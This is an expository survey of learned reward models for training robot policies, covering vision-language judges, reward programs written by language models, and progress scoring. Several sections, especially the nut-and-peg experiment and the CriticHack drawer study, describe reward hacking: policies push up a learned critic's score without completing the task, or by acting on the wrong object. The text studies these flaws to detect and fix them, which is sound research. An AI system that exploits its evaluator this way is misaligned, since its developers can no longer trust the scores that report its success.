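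A bare yes or no also discards information. Before a model answers, it computes a probability for every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, use this probability as a *progress reward*, a score for how far a task has advanced. Their prompt contains a robot video, a statement that the robot completes the task, and the question of whether the statement is true. The reward at time t is

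rₜ = log p("True" | video up to t, instruction)

If the probability rises from 1% to 20% as the video continues, the reward rises from −4.6 to −1.6. The model doesn't have to be trained for this or express progress as a number. An earlier method, GVL, prompts the model to write a completion percentage for each frame of a shuffled video, which open models do poorly.

With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, TOPReward's scores had a rank correlation of 0.942 with the true order of the frames on 497 successful episodes from real robots. GVL reached 0.316 with the same model, and Robometer, a reward model trained on robot data, reached 0.858. On another dataset, where both methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, GVL reached 0.572 and TOPReward 0.430. Chen and colleagues suspect that TOPReward did worse there because Gemini's interface puts every prompt into a chat format, which also hurt TOPReward on open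 models.

A reward that simply increased with time would score a perfect 1 on this measure, whatever the robot did. The team therefore also paired 150 successful videos with the wrong instructions. The average reward fell from −1.68 to −5.04, or from a probability of about 19% to 0.6%, so TOPReward does respond to the instruction. But the robot completed the task in every video, and the probability with the correct instruction was still only about 19%, so it can't be read as the chance of success.

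It is more useful for ranking. A version that combines several prompts ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time with the 8B model, and about 97% with a larger one. The team also used TOPReward to weight the steps of demonstrations before cloning:

weight = min(exp(0.2 · (rₜ − rₜ₋₁)), 2)

A step that raises the reward by 2 counts about 1.5 times as much as a step that leaves it unchanged, and a step that lowers it by 2 counts about two thirds as much. Weighting steps this way raised the total score on six real-robot tasks, with ten trials each, from 28.7 to 40.7 out of 60, including partial credit for completed subtasks. Here too, the robot copied demonstrations and never searched for high-reward situations.

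A score used to decide which attempts count as successes needs a threshold. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) improved a robot policy using videos from a learned simulator, keeping only those that a vision-language model judged successful. When the model gave direct yes-or-no answers, it accepted 8 of 18 failures in a hand-labelled sample. Requiring a probability of "yes" above 0.8 substantially reduced such errors. The team also fine-tuned the model on labelled attempts by the robot, because they found it wasn't accurate enough without this training.

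### Writing the reward as a program

The early systems that translated commands into formal rewards needed a programmer to define every condition in advance. A language model can now write the conditions itself. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the available variables. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python, and Eureka trains a policy on each one. Eureka then sends the best function back to GPT-4 with a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and prompts it for 16 improved versions. For each task, the team ran five searches of five rounds each, for a total of 400 reward functions.

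One published example is a reward for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation. The first version adds a term for the correct orientation to the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so it rewards the hand for staying away from the object. A later version replaces the distance with exp(−10 × distance), which is largest when the fingertip touches the object. It also makes the orientation term stricter and adds a penalty for fast rotation.

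The penalty mistakenly shrinks as speed rises above 0.5. It is zero below that threshold and exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)) above it, so it falls from 1 just above the threshold to 0.007 at a speed of 1.5. The hand can therefore avoid nearly all of the penalty by turning the object faster. This mistake is much easier to find in code than it would be in a neural reward model with millions of weights.

Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by human experts on 24 of 29 simulated tasks. Without the record of the reward's parts, the average score fell by 28.6% on one of the two groups of tasks. The team also used Eureka to train a simulated hand to spin a pen, which they believe no one had done before.

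However, Eureka selects the best function by measuring each policy with a ground-truth reward. It can turn a correct but unhelpful check, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, into a reward that an agent can learn from. If no such check exists, Eureka cannot select a function this way, so Ma and colleagues suggest having a person watch the behaviour and describe what should change. In a test with a running humanoid, most of the 20 users preferred the behaviour this produced to that from the original Eureka reward, although the robot ran a little more slowly.

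Demonstrations can also replace the check. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, infer a reward program from expert behaviour, without a task description or a ground-truth reward. A language model compares expert states with states from random behaviour and writes candidate programs. The fitness of a program r is the quantity that AIRL's discriminator maximises:

f(r) = average of log D over expert states + average of log(1 − D) over other states

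D is the discriminator from AIRL, with the program's output in place of the neural network's. Programs with higher fitness are more likely to be chosen for revision. For each revision, the language model receives the program and a sample of the states the program scored badly. GRACE then trains a policy on the best program, adds the policy's states to the negatives, and repeats the search. Adding these states should eventually mislabel some of the agent's successes, as in AGILE.

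On four simulated movement tasks, policies trained on GRACE's programs, written with the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B, scored 83% to 98% as high as policies trained on the true reward. GAIL with 200 demonstrations did worse on three of the tasks and better on the humanoid. GRACE needed about 2,000 calls to the language model per task. Its programs can reward only what they can compute from the state, so a program that checks whether a nut is on a peg needs the nut's position. In the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that reward programs suit simulators and instrumented environments, because the necessary variables are often unavailable in the open world.

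### Rising reward without success

A robot with only a camera therefore still depends on a model that can evaluate images. Gumbsch and colleagues tested whether rewards from such a model alone are enough to train a policy. The task was to pick up a nut and place it onto a peg in MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. At every step, Qwen3-VL-8B received frames from the episode so far and returned 1 if it classified the task as done and 0 otherwise. The policy earned more reward as training went on but never completed the task.

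The judge's answers on demonstrations show what went wrong. It accepted 5.3% of the clips in which the task was unfinished, often while the arm was still picking up the nut, but only 0.6% of the clips in which the task was finished. Unfinished clips were therefore almost nine times as likely to earn a reward. The judge also always gives the same answer to the same frames, so once the policy finds a situation that the judge wrongly accepts, it can return there in every episode.

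Asking at every step made this failure particularly easy to see, because the policy could collect many false rewards in one episode. In all their other experiments, Gumbsch and colleagues asked only once, at the end of the episode, which also saves a lot of computation.

### Correcting the prompt

Their method, *Demo2Reward*, changes the instruction in the judge's prompt but not the judge's weights. It starts with a few demonstrations, three per task in simulation, in which every step is labelled by whether the task is finished. Each demonstration yields one clip per step: the first frame, the first two frames, and so on. Three demonstrations of 100 steps would give 300 labelled clips. Most are failures, and those that stop just before the task is finished are near misses, a kind of example that PAKT's developers had to collect by hand.

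A second vision-language model then rewrites the instruction. Each of 100 rounds works as follows:

1. The second model receives the current instruction, a labelled demonstration, the judge's error rates, and five clips that the judge got wrong.
2. It explains the errors and proposes a new instruction.
3. The judge scores all the clips using the new instruction.
4. Demo2Reward keeps the new instruction if its objective has improved, and otherwise returns to the old one.

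The objective is

O = TNR + 0.01 · TPR

TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of finished clips that it accepts. Because TPR has a small weight, one percentage point of false positives lowers the score as much as missing every success. A judge that always answers 0 therefore scores 1.00, more than any judge that wrongly accepts over 1% of the unfinished clips. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely recovers once it reaches an instruction that makes the judge always answer 0. They therefore run the search ten times, using each of two models as the rewriter for five runs, and keep the instruction with the highest objective.

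They give the judge's error rates before and after for four tasks:

| Task | Finished clips accepted, before → after | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place a can in its container | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Put a nut on a peg (MetaWorld) | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |

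For the can, the objective rose from 0.749 to 1.007. For the stick, the original instruction made the judge reject everything, but the search found one that didn't. For the square nut, the new instruction removed the last 1.4% of false positives but made the judge miss 14 out of 15 successes. Missing successes slows training because the agent gets fewer rewards, but it usually does less damage than false positives.

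These rates come from the same demonstrations that Demo2Reward used to choose the instructions. Three demonstrations contain many clips but little variety, so a false positive rate of zero doesn't guarantee that the judge will reject every failure by a learning agent.

Many of the new instructions read like careful definitions. The one for the nut and peg in MetaWorld requires the nut to be fully seated with no visible gap. Others seem wrong. One calls a blue stick red, another for pushing a mug under a coffee machine also requires a small green dot near the spout, and one for closing a box requires the box to be off the table. Gumbsch and colleagues explain that such wording can match how the judge perceives the scene better than an accurate description does. But it may also describe a coincidence in the demonstrations, like the worktop under the fruit bowl, and then the judge may fail in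 a different scene.

### Training on the corrected rewards

The main test trained policies on four MetaWorld tasks, with ten runs for each reward. The learning algorithm starts from a cloned policy and improves it by trial and error. Even with the ground-truth reward, success peaked at only about 60–80%. The policies trained on RoboCLIP and on RoboReward, a judge fine-tuned on robot recordings, achieved no meaningful success. GVL and the judge with its original instruction worked on some tasks but stayed well below the ground-truth reward. Demo2Reward did better than these four, raising success by up to 40%, and came close to the ground-truth reward on pushing the mug.

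It also beat the original instruction on the can and square-nut tasks, even though its square-nut instruction accepted so few successes. With another learning algorithm, it matched or beat the original instruction on two MetaWorld tasks. Repeating the search produced different instructions but similar success rates, so the result doesn't depend on one particular wording.

A real robot arm then learned to put a lid on a pot. The search used ten demonstrations. After about 100 practice episodes, the policy trained with Demo2Reward had a success rate 20% higher than the one trained with the original instruction, and about the same as one trained with a programmed reward. The programmed reward only checked whether the robot's hand was within a few centimetres of a target position, not whether the lid was on the pot.

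Simpler ways of improving the judge didn't work. On two MetaWorld tasks, policies did worse when the judge received a complete demonstration video as an example, had to explain its answers, or saw every frame of the attempt instead of five. A judge with four times as many parameters performed the same or worse, whereas Rocamonde and colleagues found that only the largest CLIP model worked. Demonstrations helped when Demo2Reward turned them into a written definition, but not when the judge had to infer the definition from the video.

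### Where success begins

Pretraining gives a reward model a vocabulary and the ability to recognise many things. CLIP could recognise a lotus position without being specifically taught it, and TOPReward gave matching instructions roughly 30 times the probability of mismatched ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the scores of models used without further training as a semantic prior rather than a calibrated reward.

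Knowing roughly what a task looks like isn't enough to tell when it is finished. The instruction "fit the square nut onto the square peg" doesn't specify whether the gripper may still be holding the nut, and a photograph with that caption could show either case. The labelled demonstrations resolve this ambiguity, and the new instructions for the can and the square nut both require the gripper to have let go. LC-RL often mistakenly rewarded the agent for reaching the destination while still holding the object.

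Successful demonstrations can correct only the mistakes in a reward that show up during successful attempts. The original instruction for the can mentions four containers and requires the robot to choose the corresponding one, but the new instruction allows any compartment. No demonstration shows a can in the wrong place, so the search did not penalize dropping that condition, and a robot that always chose the wrong compartment could fully satisfy the new instruction.

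## RoboReward: training a general reward model on robot recordings

Demo2Reward tunes the wording of one instruction at a time, so every new task needs new demonstrations. A general reward model would learn once from recordings of many robots doing many tasks, then score tasks it had never encountered. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trains such a model on Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million robot demonstrations with instructions, contributed by many laboratories. The main obstacle was the lack of failures in these recordings.

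A reward model needs examples of failure as well as success, but people collect demonstrations for behavioural cloning, which needs good examples to copy. If every training video shows a robot completing the instructed task, the model can get a perfect training score by ignoring the video and always answering "success". AGILE got its failures from the agent during training, but a model trained on an archive and then frozen can't get them this way.

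*Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (2021) describes LOReL, an earlier system that used recordings in which the robot often failed. The 3,000 episodes came from another project, in which a robot had been learning by trial and error at a desk. Crowd workers watched each episode and wrote a command describing whatever the robot had done. If the robot reached for a drawer and knocked over a mug, for example, the episode became a valid example of "knock over the mug". Using the learned reward and a model that predicts the results of its movements, a real robot performed five skills with an average success rate of 66%. But people had to describe every episode, and all the episodes came from one desk.

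### Making failures out of successes

Lee and colleagues create failure examples from successful recordings. They keep the video and change the instruction so that the robot's behaviour no longer satisfies it. (Zhou and Small's goal generator did the reverse, writing instructions that failed routes satisfied.) Lee and colleagues also pair the original instruction with videos cut at early, middle and late points, before the task is finished.

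Each example gets a score from 1 to 5, based only on the final state. Suppose a video shows a robot putting a pepper, lying on its side, into a pot on the stove. The table shows how this one recording can produce all five scores. The instructions about the shelf and about cleaning the pot come from Lee and colleagues, and the examples for scores 2 and 4 are invented to fit their rubric.

| Score | Meaning | Instruction | Video |
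| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Every requirement met | Put the pepper in the pot | Complete |
| 4 | One minor requirement missed | Put the pepper in the pot with its stem pointing up | Complete |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements missed | Place the pepper in the shelf | Complete |
| 2 | A small, insufficient change towards the goal | Put the pepper in the pot | Cut just after the robot lifts the pepper |
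| 1 | No relevant change | Clean the pot on the stove | Complete |

Language models rewrite the instructions. GPT-5 mini describes the video using one frame per second and plans a different kind of failure for each score from 1 to 4. A small text model, Qwen3-4B, turns the plan into instructions, and GPT-5 mini then rejects those that don't fit the rubric. This procedure is too slow to score a robot's attempts during training, so the team used its output to fine-tune two vision-language models, RoboReward 4B and RoboReward 8B, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Both take in a video and an instruction and output a score directly.

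Of the 45,072 training examples, 7,337 come from RoboArena, a project in which people scored real attempts by robot policies, many of them failures. The rest show competent demonstrations, in which the robot never drops the pepper or tips over the pot. These examples count as failures only when the instruction doesn't match the video or the video stops too early.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that this is not enough, and that reward models need recordings of real bad behaviour, even hazardous behaviour. They tested three leading robot reward models, and all three gave too much credit for unsafe interactions, poor execution and shortcuts that only look like success.

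### How accurate the scores are

Lee and colleagues measure accuracy by the *mean absolute error* (MAE), the average distance between the predicted score and the true one. Suppose a model predicts 5, 3 and 4 for three of the pepper examples, whose true scores are 5, 3 and 1. The errors are 0, 0 and 3, so the MAE is 3/3 = 1. A second model that predicts 4, 2 and 2 is off by one each time, so its MAE is also 1. However, the first model gives a high reward to a robot that never cleaned the pot, which is a much worse mistake if an agent will train on the scores.

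The team's benchmark, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot, with task descriptions that don't occur in the training set. A person checked every episode and discarded it if the score didn't fit the rubric. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models, including these five:

| Model | Overall MAE | MAE on RoboArena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
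| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

RoboReward 8B came first, ahead of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained specifically for reasoning about robots. But RoboReward's accuracy was uneven, and its error was 1.394 on one set of recordings that showed two robot arms handling a towel.

GPT-5 mini's second place probably overstates its ability, because the model was used to plan the altered instructions and to filter out examples whose scores didn't match its own assessment. The people checking the examples also saw its explanations. On RoboArena, where people supplied the scores, it did slightly worse than Qwen3-VL 8B, a much smaller model that had not been fine-tuned.

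The overall figure is an average over 23 sets of recordings, each with equal weight. RoboArena therefore provides 35% of the episodes but only about 4% of the result. This affects how one should read the team's test of the made-up failures, in which they retrained the 4B model without them:

| Training data | Overall MAE | MAE on RoboArena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
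| Without shortened videos or altered instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

An error of 1.450 is very poor, since a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2 if the five scores were equally common. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's real failures, which all involve one type of robot, are too narrow to train a general reward model. That seems right, but the other 22 sets contain only demonstrations and failures made by the same procedure as the training data. Some of the improvement may come from learning what these artificial failures look like, and training on them made no difference on the real failures in RoboArena.

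Most of the rivals in this comparison date from 2025. In October 2026, Leng, Man and colleagues (2026), in *FLORA*, published results for newer models on the same benchmark:

| Model | Overall MAE |
| --- | --- |
| Flora | 0.400 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.554 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.780 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.833 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.882 |

RoboReward 8B still beats most of the general models, which are far larger, but GPT-6 Astra has overtaken it. The new leader, Flora, is another model fine-tuned on robot recordings. Leng and colleagues attribute its lead over GPT-6 Astra to scoring partly completed tasks more accurately.

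A model can have a low error on complete episodes and still not detect when something goes wrong. Leng and colleagues also had people label 40 episodes of two-armed robots in half-second steps. GPT-6 Astra recognised none of the steps where the robot failed. Flora recognised 53.3% of them but also labelled about 11% of the normal steps as failures.

### Training robots on the scores

Before building their dataset, Lee and colleagues tested in simulation which kind of reward to learn. They fine-tuned a vision-language model to predict either whether the robot succeeded or how much progress it made, then trained policies on those predictions. The learned progress rewards worked nearly as well as the ground-truth reward, while the learned success reward did much worse. Five levels of progress worked as well as a continuous scale, and people find five levels easier to label consistently.

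They then trained policies with reward models of varying accuracy, using the original vision-language model and versions of it saved at different stages of fine-tuning. A model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of the resulting policy. The models differed widely in quality but probably made similar kinds of mistakes. The correlation is therefore good evidence that a bad reward model produces a bad policy, but weaker evidence about how to choose between two models with similar errors and different training.

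The main test used a real robot arm and two tasks, putting a toy monkey on a yellow towel and opening a drawer. The arm started with a cloned policy that turns random noise into movements. The learning algorithm, DSRL, leaves the policy unchanged and learns which noise to feed it. The robot received its reward at the end of each episode and trained for 6,000 steps.

| Reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
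| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judgement of success | 75% | 90% |

Each percentage comes from 20 trials, so a policy that succeeds in 10 of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The improvement over the starting policy is far too large to be luck. But RoboReward and the human judge differ by only five successes on one task and two on the other, so we can't tell from these trials how much worse RoboReward is.

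Gemini's mistakes show why the robot learned so little from its reward. Gemini gave a 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and a 2 to one that opened it. It also gave a 5 when the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel, the same kind of error found in LC-RL's reward on carrying tasks. When Lee and colleagues prompted Gemini to describe the failed drawer attempt, it wrote that the fingers closed around the handle and pulled, although the robot never got a proper grip.

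### The right action on the wrong object

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used the 4B version of RoboReward to train another real robot arm and found that the model often gave the highest score for unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object. In these *wrong-object failures*, the robot received a full reward and, because the score also determined when an episode ended, had no chance to try the right object.

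*TrustRoboReward* (2026) gives an example in which the instruction is to put the onion in the big pot, but the robot puts an egg there and leaves the onion on the table. The correct score is 1, but RoboReward 4B gave the attempt a 4 and RoboReward 8B gave it a 5. The models they were fine-tuned from both gave it a 5, so fine-tuning had done little to correct the mistake.

How Lee and colleagues filtered their data may be part of the reason. The prompt for planning failures suggests a wrong object as an example of a failure that scores 1. But the prompt for checking the results tells GPT-5 mini to reject an example if the main object in the instruction doesn't match the one in the video. Taken literally, this rule removes the examples that would teach a model to give no credit for the wrong object. The checking prompt also lists the wrong object as an example of score 1 in one place and of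 score 3 in another.

### Learning from comparisons

Liang and colleagues' own model, Robometer, gets more of its training from real failures, which are hard to score. If a robot carries the pepper halfway to the pot, drops it, and pushes it under the stove, it is unclear whether its progress is 50%, 10% or negative. But a successful demonstration is clearly better, and a model can learn from that comparison without anyone assigning a number to the failure.

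Robometer is a fine-tuned 4B vision-language model that makes three predictions. For each frame of a video, it estimates progress between 0 and 1 and whether the task is done. Given two videos and an instruction, it also predicts which video carries out the instruction better. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L_progress + L_success + L_preference

The preference loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the better video. The training pairs are of three kinds:

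- **Different quality.** Both videos have the same instruction, but one shows a demonstration and the other a failed or less complete attempt.
- **Different tasks.** One video carries out the instruction, while the other shows a robot doing something else. For the other video, the correct progress is 0 in every frame, however well the robot performs.
- **Rewound video.** One video runs normally. In the other, part of the recording runs backwards, so the robot appears to undo its work.

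Robometer always receives eight frames per video in these comparisons, because it might otherwise learn to judge quality by video length. It was trained on more than a million recordings of people and 21 types of robot.

Liang and colleagues tested it on 976 new recordings from three universities, which none of the compared models had trained on. The first measure in the table is the correlation between predicted progress and time within successful recordings. The second, Kendall's τ, measures how well a model ranks failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. It is the share of pairs of attempts in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

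| Model | Progress against time | Ranking of attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer, progress loss without comparisons | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Robometer, with comparisons but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Robometer, full version | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Comparisons helped even when all the recordings were successes, and adding real failures helped further. RoboReward 8B ranked attempts slightly worse than the 4B version, but its error on RoboRewardBench is much lower. Robometer's error on that benchmark is 0.750, higher than RoboReward 8B's. Which model looks best therefore depends on whether the test measures the accuracy of scores or rankings.

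On the real arm, training with Robometer raised success at a single-stage task from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. With RoboReward 4B, success reached 55%. On a two-stage task, where the reward model also had to determine when to move on to the second stage, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward did not improve it. These figures also come from 20 trials each. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward, because Lee and colleagues trained it to score completed episodes, whereas here it had to give rewards during the episode and determine when to stop.

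### What a progress reward adds

A reward given only at the end of an episode doesn't show which of the robot's movements helped. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, a progress reward can distinguish behaviour that advances the task from behaviour that achieves nothing or undoes earlier work. Progress rewards are most useful in long tasks, where an untrained robot almost never succeeds, as was the case for LC-RL's agents without a planner.

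The usual way to label progress is by time, so that a frame halfway through a demonstration counts as 50% done. This can be done automatically, without human judgement, but real tasks don't advance evenly. A robot may spend most of a demonstration lining up a key with a lock and then finish in a second. Progress also depends on what happened earlier. If the robot has to put away two identical cups, picking up the second looks almost the same as picking up the first.

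Zhang and colleagues stress that the common tests of these models measure different things. For example, the three versions of Robometer all had correlations with time between 0.93 and 0.95 on successful recordings, but their ability to rank attempts, which was the only test that included failed attempts, differed by a factor of two.

Successful policy training isn't proof of accurate scores either, because it also depends on the learning algorithm and how the robot explores. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to place a single image on a scale of 11 progress levels. The model chose exactly the right level 13.9% of the time, compared with 9.1% for random guessing. Yet in simulation, policies trained on its scores improved more than those trained on a learned completion check or on comparisons between earlier and later images.

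The accuracy a reward needs depends on its use. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), another survey, concludes that a reward must be more faithful the harder a system optimises it. Choosing among recorded paths, as in the Masked IRL tests, therefore requires less accuracy than training a policy by trial and error.

A progress reward can also encourage the agent to delay finishing. Suppose the agent receives its current progress as a reward at every step and the episode ends on success. An agent that hovers at 90% for 20 steps gets a total reward of 18, while one that finishes at once gets 1. Rewarding only changes in progress avoids this. If we ignore discounting, these rewards add up to the final progress minus the initial progress, so waiting adds nothing.

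In *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) give reward for changes in this way and let progress fall below zero. They edit images from successful recordings to show failures, such as a gripper that closes on nothing or holds the wrong object. A frame 60% of the way through a recording counts as +0.6, and its edited version counts as −0.6. A robot that picks up the wrong object therefore loses reward, even if it moves the object to the right place. With this reward, a real robot completed 71 of 80 insertions.

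### Scoring the movement

All these methods need examples of failure, whether real, relabelled or edited, but *Dream2Reward*, by Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), uses only successful recordings. It trains a model to predict how the scene would change over the next half second if the robot were doing the task properly. The reward depends on how well the actual change matches this prediction.

Let v be the predicted change in the image's embedding and u the actual change. The method compares their directions and sizes:

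a = cosine of the angle between u and v

m = the smaller of |u| and |v| divided by the larger

reward = a·m − 0.3(1 − m)

A movement that matches the prediction has a = 1 and m = 1, so its reward is 1. A movement of the right size in the opposite direction has a reward of −1. If the robot gets stuck and the scene changes only a tenth as much as predicted, m is 0.1, and the reward is 0.1 − 0.27 = −0.17 even if the direction is right. A progress score could stay high here because the gripper is still close to the object.

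The team compared reward models on 400 recordings from a real robot, 234 successes and 166 failures. They measured how often each model scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Dream2Reward did this 95% of the time, Robometer 93%, and the original Robo-Dopamine 41%, which is worse than guessing. Dream2Reward's figure fell to 80% without the instruction as input.

The high figures are less impressive than they look because 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, while every failure came from a robot policy. A detector that recognised human control perfectly but could not detect success would rank the 200 demonstrations above every failure and the other 34 successes at chance, scoring (200 + 17)/234, or 93%. A fairer test would compare successful and failed attempts by the same policy.

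The policy training is better evidence. The team trained agents from scratch in simulation to close a drawer and a microwave door, with five runs per task. Agents trained with Dream2Reward came close to full success on both tasks, while those trained with Robo-Dopamine solved neither. For the microwave, the team also measured success at the moments in training when each reward was in its top fifth. Agents trained with Dream2Reward succeeded every time, and those trained with Robo-Dopamine succeeded 0.5% of the time, so Robo-Dopamine's reward had risen without the door closing. The team didn't repeat the experiment with Robometer.

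Dream2Reward makes one prediction for each situation, although most tasks allow several good movements. If the model predicts that the robot will reach around the left side of a bottle and the robot reaches around the right side, the reward may fall even though the robot is about to succeed.

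## CriticHack: a robot that learns to open the wrong drawer

Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave top scores to a robot that picked up the wrong object. Their own model, Robometer, makes a similar mistake. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Robometer as the reward for training a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Training increased how often the arm opened the middle drawer, but it also increased how often the arm wrongly opened the upper drawer, by about the same amount.

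### Training on the drawer task

An execution counts as a success if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open. It counts as a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer ends up less than 54 mm open and the robot opens the upper drawer, which starts partly open, more than 20 mm further. The simulator measures both distances, so the outcomes don't depend on any reward model.

After learning from demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it by trial and error with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update. A training run had 5,040 practice episodes. After each episode, Robometer received eight frames of video and the instruction "open the middle drawer", and its estimate of the probability of success was the reward.

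Other runs used a ground-truth reward, the distance the middle drawer had opened divided by 54 mm, up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points:

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground truth | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its developers' training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |

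The 1.6-point difference in the first row is well within the margin of error, so training with the ground-truth reward left wrong-object failures about unchanged. Only the reward differed between training runs, so the learned rewards caused the increase.

The last row uses the recipe Liang and colleagues published for training robots with Robometer. The robot loses a point per step, gets some of it back according to Robometer's progress score, and stops losing points once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In executions from a related experiment, 89% of wrong-object failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of successes. The wrong-object failures also passed it earlier on average, so the robot lost fewer points in them.

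The difference in wrong-object failures between the two rewards is very unlikely to be due to chance. These failures rose by 7.4 to 13.5 points in the eight runs that used Robometer's success estimate as the reward, and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the eight that used the ground-truth reward. If the choice of reward made no difference, all eight changes in one group would exceed all eight in the other only about once in 6,400 times.

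Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different drawer layout and a different initial policy, one already trained with learned rewards. Success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. The team then compared the same test episodes before and after training. Over five runs, 302 episodes that had previously failed in some other way became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Successes contributed little to the growth in wrong-object failures, since 45 successes became wrong-object failures and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

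The team also ran the simulation-trained policies on a physical robot arm with a matching cabinet, without further training. Each kind of policy got 120 trials. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of them, the policies trained on Robometer in 24.2%, and those trained on the ground-truth reward in 10.0%. The 14.2-point gap between the two rewards has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 points, so its size is uncertain, but it is clearly above zero. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the ground-truth reward. The rise with Robometer could be chance, so the real-robot trials give stronger evidence that training on Robometer made the mistake more common than that it made success more common.

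### Why the usual checks pass

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, lists three ways researchers validate these methods: agreement with human labels, the performance of policies trained with them, and behaviour under reward hacking, where training raises the reward without achieving what the reward is meant to measure. The drawer experiment illustrates why the third test is needed. Robometer distinguished successes from failures well, and the policy it trained succeeded more often, so a researcher who ran only the first two tests would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

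To measure how well a score separates successes from failures, Luo and colleagues used AUROC, the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*. The curve plots the share of successes a model accepts against the share of failures it accepts, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. (Dream2Reward's 95% on robot recordings was this same measure.)

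On the initial policy's executions, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, but it fell to 0.539 when the only failures included were wrong-object ones. An AUROC of 0.539 means a robot that opened the wrong drawer outscored one that opened the right drawer about 46% of the time.

The overall figure hides this because it is an average over pairs of a success and a failure, and most failures are of another kind. Of the 512 test episodes, 88 were successes, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, in which the robot usually made little progress. Wrong-object failures are therefore 72/424, or 17%, of all failures, and

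0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

where 0.914 is the AUROC for successes against other failures. Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the first term would only have fallen to zero, and the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

Something close to that happened with the second initial policy. Across nearly 21,000 executions from that experiment, including those of trained policies, Robometer ranked wrong-object failures above successes more often than not (AUROC 0.372), though its overall AUROC was still 0.813. In 13 of the 16 highest-scoring executions, the robot had opened the wrong drawer.

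Changing the instruction while keeping the videos the same shows what Robometer fails to recognise. The team rescored 3,584 executions in this way:

| Instruction | Opened the middle drawer | Opened the upper drawer instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open the middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Robometer's scores drop sharply when the instruction is about a cup, so the model responds to the kind of task. But when the instruction names the top drawer, the score for opening the middle one goes up. RoboReward 8B has the same problem. Given the instruction "open the top drawer", it gave an average of 4.91 out of 5 to executions that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to those that opened the top one.

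Robometer's mismatched training examples may explain this. A model can usually reject a video of a different task by recognising the action or the scene, but to reject the wrong drawer, it has to locate the drawer that the instruction names. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples that show the same action on another object in the same scene.

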